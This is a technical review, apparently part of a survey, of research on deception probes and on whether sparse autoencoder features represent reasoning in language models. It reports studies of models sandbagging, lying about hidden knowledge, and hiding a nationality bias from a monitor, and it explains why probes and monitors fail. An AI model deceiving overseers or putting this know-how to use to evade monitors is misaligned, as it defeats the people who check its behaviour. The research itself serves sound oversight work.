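Text other than the prompt can also reveal deception. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy after removing tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt or reasoning that described it. Removing such tokens is standard practice when testing monitors that read a model's output. The probes' AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.38.

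The researchers also trained model organisms that showed the behaviour without putting it into words. Probes detected bias in these models with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text. For sandbagging, the AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.89.

A score of 0.51 is close to chance, but it doesn't prove that the probe missed something. The sandbagging model may have learned to give wrong answers without representing them as deliberate underperformance. The filtering results are also ambiguous, because the removed tokens could have carried information about the model's internal state as well as visible clues. Even so, a probe that works only when the text reveals the behaviour adds little to a careful reading of the text.

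Probes for malicious intent can depend even more on wording. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing highly predictive words cut their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, meaning the probes then usually ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones.

Changes in style can cause similar failures, but these seem easier to fix. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) studied Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to 0.979–0.983. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but the original training data was too narrow for the probes to learn to use it.

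Varied styles don't necessarily help with new kinds of deception, though. The probes in that study also failed to transfer between domains, and the choice of layer didn't explain the failure. Using a single dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80, while using five or more recovered the signal. The study presents this as evidence against a single deception direction.

### One probe or several

If instruction-pair probes depend so much on their prompts, better prompts might fix them. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, facts, tokens and layer. The choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts.

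The researchers' conclusion that these probes detect the intention to deceive goes beyond the evidence. The honest and deceptive training examples differ only in their prompts, and the prompt would have a large effect on a probe's output whether the probe had learned the intention or only the effects of the prompt's wording.

They also wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, including bluffs, white lies and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard prompt gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using separate validation examples, reached 0.721, a gain of only 0.032. Choosing the best deception-type probe for each dataset gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108.

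The gain of 0.108 is probably too high, because the researchers used the test results to choose the probes, and some will have scored best partly by luck. To check this, they repeatedly split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% expected by chance, so luck doesn't explain all of the gain.

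They also created new test data for each type of deception, so that they could choose the matching probe in advance. The matching probe beat the standard probe for 12 of the 16 types, but was among the top three for only eight. Matching a probe to a type of deception seems to help, but the 16 categories correspond only loosely to what the probes detect.

In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allowed it to omit or downplay information, and a customer asked about past software problems. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest the probe may have been responding to the mismatch between telling the truth and doing a spokesperson's job. A probe trained on prompts about overt lies classified the answer correctly. The standard probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

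Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe to match. This is sensible if they know which kind to expect, but a model might deceive them in a way they haven't considered.

*Rift* (2026) offers some evidence for a more general signal. A deception detector built on Qwen worked on two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and deception probes also transferred across formats and languages. The lying prompts were longer than the honest ones, so the researchers ruled out length as an explanation by padding the honest prompts to the same length and repeating the language tests. But the models lied because a prompt told them to, so the probes may have detected something that different models share when they follow such instructions.

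### Lies that models tell on their own

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, is a harder test. According to Al Zami and colleagues, it contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, all generated by four open-weight models. On most of the datasets, probes trained on instruction pairs had a balanced accuracy near chance, which is 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly.

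In the hardest dataset, a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question, although researchers have shown that it does. The instruction-pair probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, far worse than chance. A similar probe at the model's middle layer usually scored lies higher than honest answers, but caught none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors have particular trouble generalizing from one type of lie to another when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

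Some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong, because a model that contradicts a wrong answer key may be telling the truth. Cooney and colleagues used another AI model to check answers in a dataset where models choose wrong answers to hazardous questions. For Llama, the checker's answer differed from the supposedly correct one in 13% of the cases labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. But random labelling errors would push an AUROC towards 0.5, so they are a poor explanation for 0.12.

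Lie detectors may fail because they were trained on lies that someone else wrote. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's research blog, tested this by training detectors on models' own lies. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess-playing model learned that its developers would delete it if it played too well. In another, the model picked an answer because it had a star next to it, then gave an explanation that didn't mention the star.

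The researchers first recorded the model's answer to a neutral question, then applied pressure and checked whether the model contradicted that answer. GPT-5 reviewed the resulting labels and changed about a quarter of them. The detectors were Gemma 3 models fine-tuned to classify answers as lies or not, rather than linear probes.

Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie in the training data. On other types, it reached only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Training on more types of lie didn't help. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98–0.99 when the researchers simply prompted it to detect its own lies.

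The fine-tuned detectors mostly transferred between lies that looked similar. A detector trained on one false claim of inability also worked when a model deliberately played bad chess, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that models may also lack access to the causes of some answers. A model that chose the starred answer may have no access to the star's influence on that choice. In that case, its false explanation isn't a lie, and asking the model to detect a lie won't work.

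Cooney and colleagues tried to build model organisms that definitely held the beliefs they lied about. They fine-tuned 13 reasoning models to have hidden knowledge or behaviours and deny them when asked. One model believed the user was a woman. It translated "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine form "allée", but denied knowing the user's gender. The translation is better evidence of a belief than the model's description would be, because it shows the model using the information.

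Apollo's type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies induced by prompts, but only 0.52 on the fine-tuned models. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, so the thresholds were part of the problem. A language model that could also read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had kept only examples where the reasoning contained evidence of the belief.

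The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to keep the same secret about the user's gender. Apollo's type of probe scored at chance on this model too, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie even when the model hadn't been fine-tuned. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its lower score on the other model.

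Across 31 models, all the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested, including probes, tended to do better on prompted lies from more capable models. They didn't test whether the same was true of lies that models had learned to tell through fine-tuning.

### Looking for a direction that transfers

Yoo and Skapars, whose role-play probe did poorly on sandbagging, looked for the part of the activations that would transfer to new kinds of deception. They split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the training activations vary along them. They trained probes on Apollo's role-play data and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging.

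First, they chose components by checking which ones helped on labelled test data. Using about 15 components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 when the model reported on an inside trade, and from 0.606 to 0.832 for sandbagging. The components the original probe relied on most were not the ones that transferred best.

Someone looking for a new kind of deception wouldn't have those labelled examples. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe how training examples with high and low values along each component differed, and rate how widely that difference would apply. Using the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC to 0.881 for insider trading but only 0.662 for sandbagging. The insider-trading result is encouraging, though it comes from one fairly small model and one training set.

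In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) used characters instead of labelled lies to find directions for their probes. They had two small Llama models answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character, then trained probes using only the three directions along which these averages varied most. These probes generally transferred better between datasets than ordinary probes, though some did worse on the data they were trained on.

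Al Zami and colleagues tried this approach on larger models. On Llama-3.3-70B, the original direction between honest and deceptive characters had an AUROC of only 0.148 for false denials of knowledge. The deceptive characters had all lied by controlling what they disclosed, and none had pretended to be ignorant. The ranking improved after the researchers added four characters who pretended to be ignorant and six honest counterparts.

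But the new direction mostly responded to the words of a denial. Of the 139 lies in Llama's dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether an answer was a denial detected lies with an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. The researchers then looked only at answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. At the model's middle layer, none of the character directions separated the two groups better than random directions could.

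Al Zami and colleagues also built a knowledge direction. They used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they inserted the same denials in place of the model's own answer. They then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones.

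This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The wording of the answers can't explain this success, but differences between the questions might, because a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time. This explanation is less likely because a second, more closely matched set of questions also produced a direction that met the researchers' criteria.

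Neither approach produced a reliable monitor. When the researchers set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

### Whether anyone can label strategic deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that the main obstacle to testing deception detectors is the lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. It is hard to find any clear cases of strategic deception.

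Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door because it wants to play can make its owner think it needs the toilet. The dog may be trying to create this false belief, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog changes its behaviour when its owner is clearly sceptical.

The same question arises for a model trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have been planning to hide its bias or have learned a habit of writing this way.

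Role-play is another difficulty. In one test prompt, the model is a secret service agent and the President asks whether classified documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false reassurance, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in this test collection, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Apollo's insider-trading test has the same problem, since the model may treat the scenario as fiction in which it plays a dishonest trader and there is no real manager.

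A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was another model called Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit it wasn't. It usually dropped less plausible roles when they told it to stop. Gemini may have believed it was Qwen, in which case it wasn't lying.

Researchers have proposed several ways around these problems:

- **Detecting lies instead of deception.** Lies are easier to produce, but researchers still need to know what the model believes. A lie detector would also miss a model that misleads people using only true statements, unless someone asked it the right follow-up questions.
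- **Using the chain of thought for labels.** This works when the model writes that it intends to deceive. But a detector that passes such a test may recognise only deception that the model puts into words.
- **Training models to hold a known belief and lie about it.** Researchers still have to check that the training worked. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity here, because showing that a model believes something it denies is itself a form of lie detection. Their tests therefore include only lies that someone can already detect in some way.
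- **Studying models that take actions.** If an agent's actions contradict what it says, researchers have stronger evidence of deception than from conversation alone. They may still struggle to distinguish a plan from a learned habit.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether detectors trained on simple lies also work on strategic deception. Better labels might not be enough, because models may have no internal signal common to all deception. Interrogators can sometimes catch liars because lying tends to make people stressed, but language models may have no equivalent.

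This objection weakens Apollo's good results, and some of the bad ones too, since a probe can't detect an intention that a model organism never had. But it doesn't explain every failure, because a probe that scores "[11]" as a more truthful answer to 7 + 6 than "(13)" is wrong by any reasonable definition.

Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among many in an audit. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that it does not believe it has a particular goal. Current results are compatible with the weak hope, because an auditor can follow up a probe's alarms with other tests even if the probe only detects something that often accompanies lying. The strong hope is still far from being met. Using a probe's score as a training target is also risky, because the probe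 may then stop being informative.

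## Whether sparse autoencoder features represent reasoning

A reasoning model might write "Wait, let me check that" and then redo a sum. An SAE feature that is active at that point might represent the checking, or it might only respond to the word "wait". Checking and writing "wait" can each occur without the other, so a researcher who confuses them could misjudge what the model is doing.

### Dictionaries for DeepSeek R1

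*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the first public SAEs for a full-size reasoning model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. Goodfire trained one SAE on general reasoning and another on mathematics. Some features seemed to match behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, in which the model abandons one approach and tries another.

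Steering with these features failed at the beginning of R1's chain of thought and worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", so Goodfire suspects that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. R1's activations give this some support. Language models usually have a few tokens with unusually large activations at the start of a response, but in R1 these also appeared towards the end of the opening phrase. A researcher who steered only the first few tokens could have wrongly concluded that R1's features have no effect.

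R1 also responded oddly to strong steering. As a feature is turned up, most models fixate on its concept and eventually stop making sense. With some features, R1 instead returned to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent. Goodfire guesses that reasoning models learn to notice when they are confused and correct themselves. Goodfire hasn't studied either effect systematically, but both are good reasons to test several strengths and starting points before deciding that a feature has no effect.

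### Features chosen by their words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning features in a smaller model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on R1's outputs. They compared R1's reasoning with ordinary written solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that R1 used much more often and that suggest thinking aloud, such as "wait" and "maybe". They then scored each of their SAE's 65,536 features:

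ReasonScore = p_in × H^0.7 − p_out

Here p_in is the feature's share of all feature activation near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and p_out is its share everywhere else. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. It is 1 if the feature responds to all of them equally and 0 if it responds to only one.

For example, suppose a feature accounts for 0.4% of the activation near the ten words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it activates equally on all ten, its score is 0.4% − 0.1% = 0.3%. If it activates on only two of them, equally, H is 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.07%. If it activates only on "wait", the score is −0.1%. ReasonScore therefore gives low scores to features for single words, but a feature for the conversational style that all ten words share would score highly.

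The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They tried steering with all 46 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and tested the most promising further on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The table gives accuracy, with the average length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens in brackets.

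| Feature added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Six features, including the first three in the table, raised accuracy on all three tests. The paper's abstract reports that steering raised performance by 2.2% and lengthened reasoning by 20.5%, but on MATH-500 those figures come from different features, 4395 and 16778. The feature with the largest gain on AIME, 61104, made the reasoning slightly shorter, so longer reasoning doesn't explain all of the improvement.

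The gains are also less certain than they look. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so feature 61104's improvement amounts to four more correct answers. The gains on MATH-500 are probably overstated, because the researchers used that test to choose the features. They compared the steered model with the unsteered one, but steering with random features at the same strength would have been a better control.

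Galichin and colleagues also used stage-wise diffing to test whether the features came from reasoning training. None of the 46 features were present in the starting SAE, which they had trained on the base model and ordinary text. When they switched only the text to reasoning text, 4% of the features appeared, and when they switched only the model to the reasoning model, none did. When they switched both, 51–60% appeared, depending on which they switched first. This is decent evidence that the features depend on something in the fine-tuned model as well as on the words in the text. What the features represent is still unclear, because fine-tuning could also have given the model a stronger internal signal for its new style of writing.

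In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein had small Pythia models solve arithmetic word problems with and without a chain of thought, then copied a small set of SAE features from the runs with a chain of thought into the runs without one. This raised the probability of the answer. The copied features evidently carried something useful, though Pythia models have had no reasoning training.

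### Three criteria and a search for counterexamples

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that much of this work can't distinguish reasoning from the language that accompanies it. They propose that a genuine reasoning feature must meet three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
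- **Non-spurious correlation:** It stays inactive on text that contains phrases like "therefore" or "let us consider" but no reasoning.
- **Semantic invariance:** It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words or a different style.

Features that meet the first criterion were easy to find. The researchers compared reasoning passages with general web text and picked the 100 features whose peak activation differed most between the two. They did this in 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer and a reasoning dataset.

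To test the second criterion, they found the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. Some versions added three tokens at the start of the passage, scattered them through it or replaced random words with them. Others inserted short phrases, or tokens along with the words that usually came before them. Between 45% and 90% of the candidate features in each configuration became more active.

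Those percentages include some small effects, because the researchers counted a feature if its average activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations under the most effective kind of insertion. Across the 14 configurations in their main results, 23–66% of the candidates rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a large effect.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro then searched for counterexamples to the features that passed this test. It read passages that activated a feature and guessed what pattern the feature was detecting. It then wrote text that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to avoid the pattern. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it produced at least half of the feature's highest activation on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if the activation fell below a twentieth of that level. Gemini had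 up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

Ma and colleagues ran this search on 248 features, and Gemini classified none of them as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

One of the models was the same fine-tuned Llama, with the same SAE, that Galichin and colleagues had studied. Inserted tokens activated 77% of its candidates on mathematics and 59% on general questions, and none of the 40 features that went on to the counterexample search passed it. However, Ma and colleagues chose the candidates by comparing reasoning with web text rather than by ReasonScore, so their results aren't a direct test of the 46 features.

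They also steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three candidates. The abstract reports "minimal changes" on the benchmarks, but the results include some large falls. Steering with one feature reduced accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%. Another reduced it to 20.2%, and reduced accuracy on AIME from 26.7% to 10.0%. Only the third had a small effect. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. These features clearly affected the model, but it may have stopped giving usable answers, in which case the fall is poor evidence that the feature represents reasoning.

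### Why sparsity might favour the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this problem. They model an activation during reasoning as

h = a v + b g

where v is a fixed direction for a cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and is spread evenly over n directions at right angles to each other and to v. The number b sets its overall strength.

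They then assume a perfect dictionary that contains v and all n of the other directions. The strengths z minimise the usual loss with an L1 penalty:

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Because the directions are perpendicular, each strength can be solved for separately. The solution moves every strength towards zero by λ/2 and sets any strength smaller than λ/2 to zero.

Suppose b = 1 and λ = 0.5, so the threshold is 0.25. A cue with strength 1 keeps a strength of 0.75, however large n is. When the varied content is spread over 16 directions, its typical strength in each is 1/√16 = 0.25, right at the threshold. With 64 directions, the typical strength is 0.125, so a direction survives only if its strength is at least twice the typical value. With 144 directions, its strength has to be at least three times the typical value.

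The theorem limits the share of the varied content's squared length that survives on average:

share ≤ 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

Here φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u. In the example, u takes the values 1, 2 and 3, so at most about 48%, 5% and 0.3% of the varied content remains. The exact values are lower, at about 15%, 1% and 0.04%. The cue keeps 56% of its squared length in all three cases.

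An SAE could therefore represent "wait" and lose most of the reasoning around it, even with a perfect dictionary. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that the varied content is spread evenly over many directions. A model might instead use a small number of reasoning operations, such as checking a sum or splitting a problem into cases, each with its own direction. Only a few would then be active at once, and an SAE could represent them well. We can't determine from the theorem which description is closer to the truth.

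The theory is also weaker for TopK SAEs. Ma and colleagues prove a similar limit for them, but with 20 active features and 144 directions the limit is 185%, which rules out nothing because it is above 100%. They describe the theory as motivation for their experiments, which seems right.

### What the failed tests leave open

The three criteria are strict. The "living room" feature would fail a similar test of invariance, even though it accurately detected the English phrase. A thorough search might also find counterexamples for many features whose labels nobody disputes. Running the same search on those features would show how much weight to give a failure.

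Cue words may also be part of how a reasoning model works, since writing "wait" can make the model more likely to go back and check. Ma and colleagues accept that a feature for "wait" could change the model's behaviour this way, but point out that the feature wouldn't then represent the checking. This distinction is important for monitoring because if a feature tracks only the word, a monitor could get the same information by searching the text.

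Reasoning could also be spread over many features, none of which would pass the tests alone. The refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B was spread out in this way, and even the best combination of 64 features left most of it unexplained. Ma and colleagues say that their results don't rule this out for reasoning, and that they tested only features chosen by comparing activations on two kinds of text. Their evidence is therefore strong against calling a single feature "reasoning" because it is more active on reasoning text, but much weaker against the idea that SAEs capture some part of reasoning.

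### Reading steps instead of tokens

Tokens may also be the wrong unit of analysis. Checking a sum might take 30 tokens, and most of the activation at any one token may represent spelling, grammar and the next word. Several groups have therefore trained SAEs on longer stretches of text.

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided a small reasoning model's chains of thought into steps at line breaks. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the activations at those breaks, a method they call RISE. GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection, backtracking or something else. They then averaged the directions of features that were active mainly on reflection steps and steered the model with the average.

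On problems from AIME 2025, the model normally produced 90.5 reflection steps. Suppressing the direction cut this to as few as 58.6, and amplifying it raised it to as many as 166.9. The SAE was trained only on mathematics, but the direction also worked on science and logic questions.

Zhang and colleagues found another direction by searching for features that made the model more confident about its next token. Steering with it cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while the number of correct answers out of 30 fell by only one. Steps also began less often with words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" and more often with numbers.

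This is impressive control over how the model writes, but it doesn't answer Ma and colleagues' objection. The researchers steered the final layer at the token that ends each step, where no later layers remain to process the change, so it can directly affect only the choice of the next token. A direction that makes "Wait" more or less likely could produce all of these results. The small loss in accuracy suggests that much of the lost reflection contributed little to the answers.

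In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate what each reasoning step adds. Their encoder takes the problem, the earlier steps and the current step as input, and compresses the current step into a sparse list of features. The decoder reconstructs the current step from these features and the earlier steps. If the step reuses the number 12 from an earlier line, the features only need to store which number to use, because the decoder already has the 12 in its input.

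To check this, the researchers took the features for a step in one problem and decoded them in the context of another. Three language models rated how independent the resulting text was of the original problem, and the average ratings were at least 4.91 out of 5. So the features seem to contain little of the background.

They also predicted the length of a step to within about two tokens, whereas features from an ordinary SAE were off by 25 or more. Results like this don't show that language models partly know a step's properties before writing it, though Yang and colleagues take them as evidence of this. The encoder has already read the whole step, and the decoder needs information about its length and wording to reproduce it. Ordinary SAE features did at least as well on one of the more abstract tests, which was to predict whether a step in a harder mathematics problem was correct.

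A more basic limitation is that the features describe the content of a reasoning step, but not necessarily what the model that wrote it was computing. This is because the encoder and decoder started as copies of small language models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and learned to compress written solutions.

### Averaging a whole turn

An SAE can also process an entire message at once. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson describe averaging the residual stream over all tokens in a conversation turn and training an SAE on the averages. The SAE needs no changes because an average of activations has the same number of entries as a single activation.

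A toy example shows why averaging activations over a turn might favour broad features. Suppose a turn has 100 tokens, and each activation contains 1 times a shared direction for "this answer is wrong" and 5 times a direction specific to that token. The specific direction is stronger at any one token, but in the average the shared direction still has a strength of 1, while each specific direction has a strength of only 0.05.

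In one example, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, and it answered 95. The most active features in an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active one in the turn-averaged SAE concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

In a broader comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred turn-averaged features to ordinary ones as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using turn-averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary features, which often respond to specific phrases. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and it studied an ordinary chat model.

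Averaging activations over each conversation turn greatly reduces the number to analyze. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), the same conversations produced 1.58 million averaged activations instead of 266 million separate ones. In long reasoning, however, an average can hide a brief but important passage, as can averaging a probe's scores. Turn-averaged features are therefore better suited to finding transcripts that deserve attention than to locating a decisive step.

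### With and without a chain of thought

If some features carry out reasoning, they should behave differently when the model doesn't reason in writing. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in two modes, one with its usual chain of thought and one with the chain of thought left empty so that the model went straight to the solution. They trained a separate SAE for each mode.

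In thinking mode, one feature accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. Without thinking, the leading feature accounted for 37 on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that thinking relies on a stable pathway, while answering directly draws on different features depending on the problem.

This conclusion is doubtful because it relies on two separate SAEs. Even SAEs trained on identical data can learn largely different features, and these two also differed in training text, batch size and training length. A difference between the dictionaries could therefore be mistaken for a difference between the modes. A single SAE trained on both modes, or a crosscoder, would give a fairer comparison.

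The researchers also suppressed the three most active thinking features while the model wrote its chain of thought. The model then almost never put its final answer in the required box, used far less mathematical notation and wrote up to 454% more text, much of it repetitive. Suppressing one feature made phrases such as "wait" and "let me think" more frequent, while suppressing another made them less frequent.

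Cheng and colleagues interpret the extra text as an attempt to compensate for the lost feature, and the formatting failures as a sign that reasoning and formatting share features. A simpler explanation is that the intervention damaged the model more generally. They chose features for their high total activation, and removing any very active feature might cause repetitive text. Suppressing equally active features unrelated to reasoning would help decide between these explanations.

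### New skills or better timing

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, use SAEs to study what reasoning training changes. Training might teach a base model skills it lacks, such as checking a result, or it might teach the model when to use skills it already has.

One group of researchers averaged reasoning models' activations over each sentence and trained SAEs with 5 to 50 features on the averages, settling on 5 to 15 for each model. Each feature serves as a category of reasoning step. When the researchers retrained one of these small SAEs from different random starting weights, 93% of the features matched, far more than in large SAEs, where such inconsistency is a common problem.

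They then built a hybrid of each base model and its reasoning version:

1. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards what the reasoning model would write.
2. The base model writes the answer, while the reasoning model reads along.
3. When the two models would choose different next tokens, the SAE identifies the category from the reasoning model's activation, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activation.

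The hybrid is judged by how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and its reasoning version it closes. On a set of school mathematics problems, one base model scored 71.5%, its reasoning version 93.4% and the hybrid 90.7%, so the hybrid closed 19.2 of the 21.9 percentage points, or 88%.

Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning alone, and their hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap across three mathematics tests. Four others were trained by distillation, and their hybrids closed an average of about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distillation, but this seems to include a ninth model trained with both methods.

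The clearest comparison is between two reasoning models built from the same 32-billion-parameter base. They scored 97.2% and 97.6% on the school problems, but the hybrid closed 94% of the gap for the one trained by reinforcement learning and only 32% for the distilled one. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation also teaches it new ones.

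The reasoning model helps the hybrid a lot by indicating throughout where the base model would do something different. Control experiments on two of the models show that this help alone isn't enough. Choosing categories at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. The claim about distillation is less secure because, as the researchers acknowledge, their method may have failed to find vectors that would work.

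These controls are better evidence for SAE features than a difference in activation between two kinds of text, because choosing the right category affected whether the base model solved the problem. The controls don't show that a category represents a mental operation such as checking. The researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next token, so some vectors may work by making the base model write "wait", after which it does the checking without further help from the vector.

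Tsatsos found that distillation changed activations much more than reinforcement learning did, which may explain why some features seem to be new. The 46 features that Galichin and colleagues couldn't find in base Llama came from a distilled model, and Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid closed almost none of the gap for the same pair of models. A dictionary trained on a base model is therefore more likely to remain useful after reinforcement learning than after distillation, at least if the reinforcement learning is no heavier than in these experiments.

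## What activations show that the written reasoning leaves out

Researchers have no independent record of the steps a model takes internally, so they can't easily show that a feature represents a step of reasoning. They can more easily check whether an intermediate answer in a chain of thought is right, whether the final response is harmful, and which answer the model ends up giving. They can train probes to predict these facts from activations in the middle of the reasoning. If a probe does better than a capable reader of the same text, the activations may contain information that the text leaves out.

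### Whether the current answer is right

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, doubts it and tries again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations at these intermediate answers indicate which ones are correct. They studied five models distilled from DeepSeek R1, and QwQ-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning. They split the reasoning into chunks, starting a new one at each paragraph that contained a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check". They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer from each chunk and compare it with the true one. The probe's input was the last layer's activation at the chunk's last token. The researchers allowed the probe an extra layer, but a linear probe was often good enough.

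On problems like those in the training data, the probes' AUROC was mostly above 0.7. It exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, though that test contained only 104 answers to 25 problems. For a smaller Llama model, a probe trained on school mathematics scored 0.80 on a harder set, close to the 0.84 of a probe trained on that set. The same probe scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles, but poor transfer is only part of the problem, because a probe trained on the puzzles reached just 0.67.

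The activations also contained some information about whether the answer would be correct before the model had finished writing it. On the harder mathematics set, the Llama probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a chunk and 79% accurate at the end. These percentages are hard to interpret because about 77% of the answers were correct, so calling every answer correct would have been about as accurate as the probe was at the end. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

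Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model early. When they accepted the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be correct, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. At a similar output length, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for stopping with the probe.

They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information. The savings are real, but the fixed rule doesn't use the text, and the main experiments don't include a classifier that does. Such a classifier might detect, for example, that the model had reached the same answer in two ways. The probe may also have detected which problems were easy, since the model answers those correctly more often. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would rule this out.

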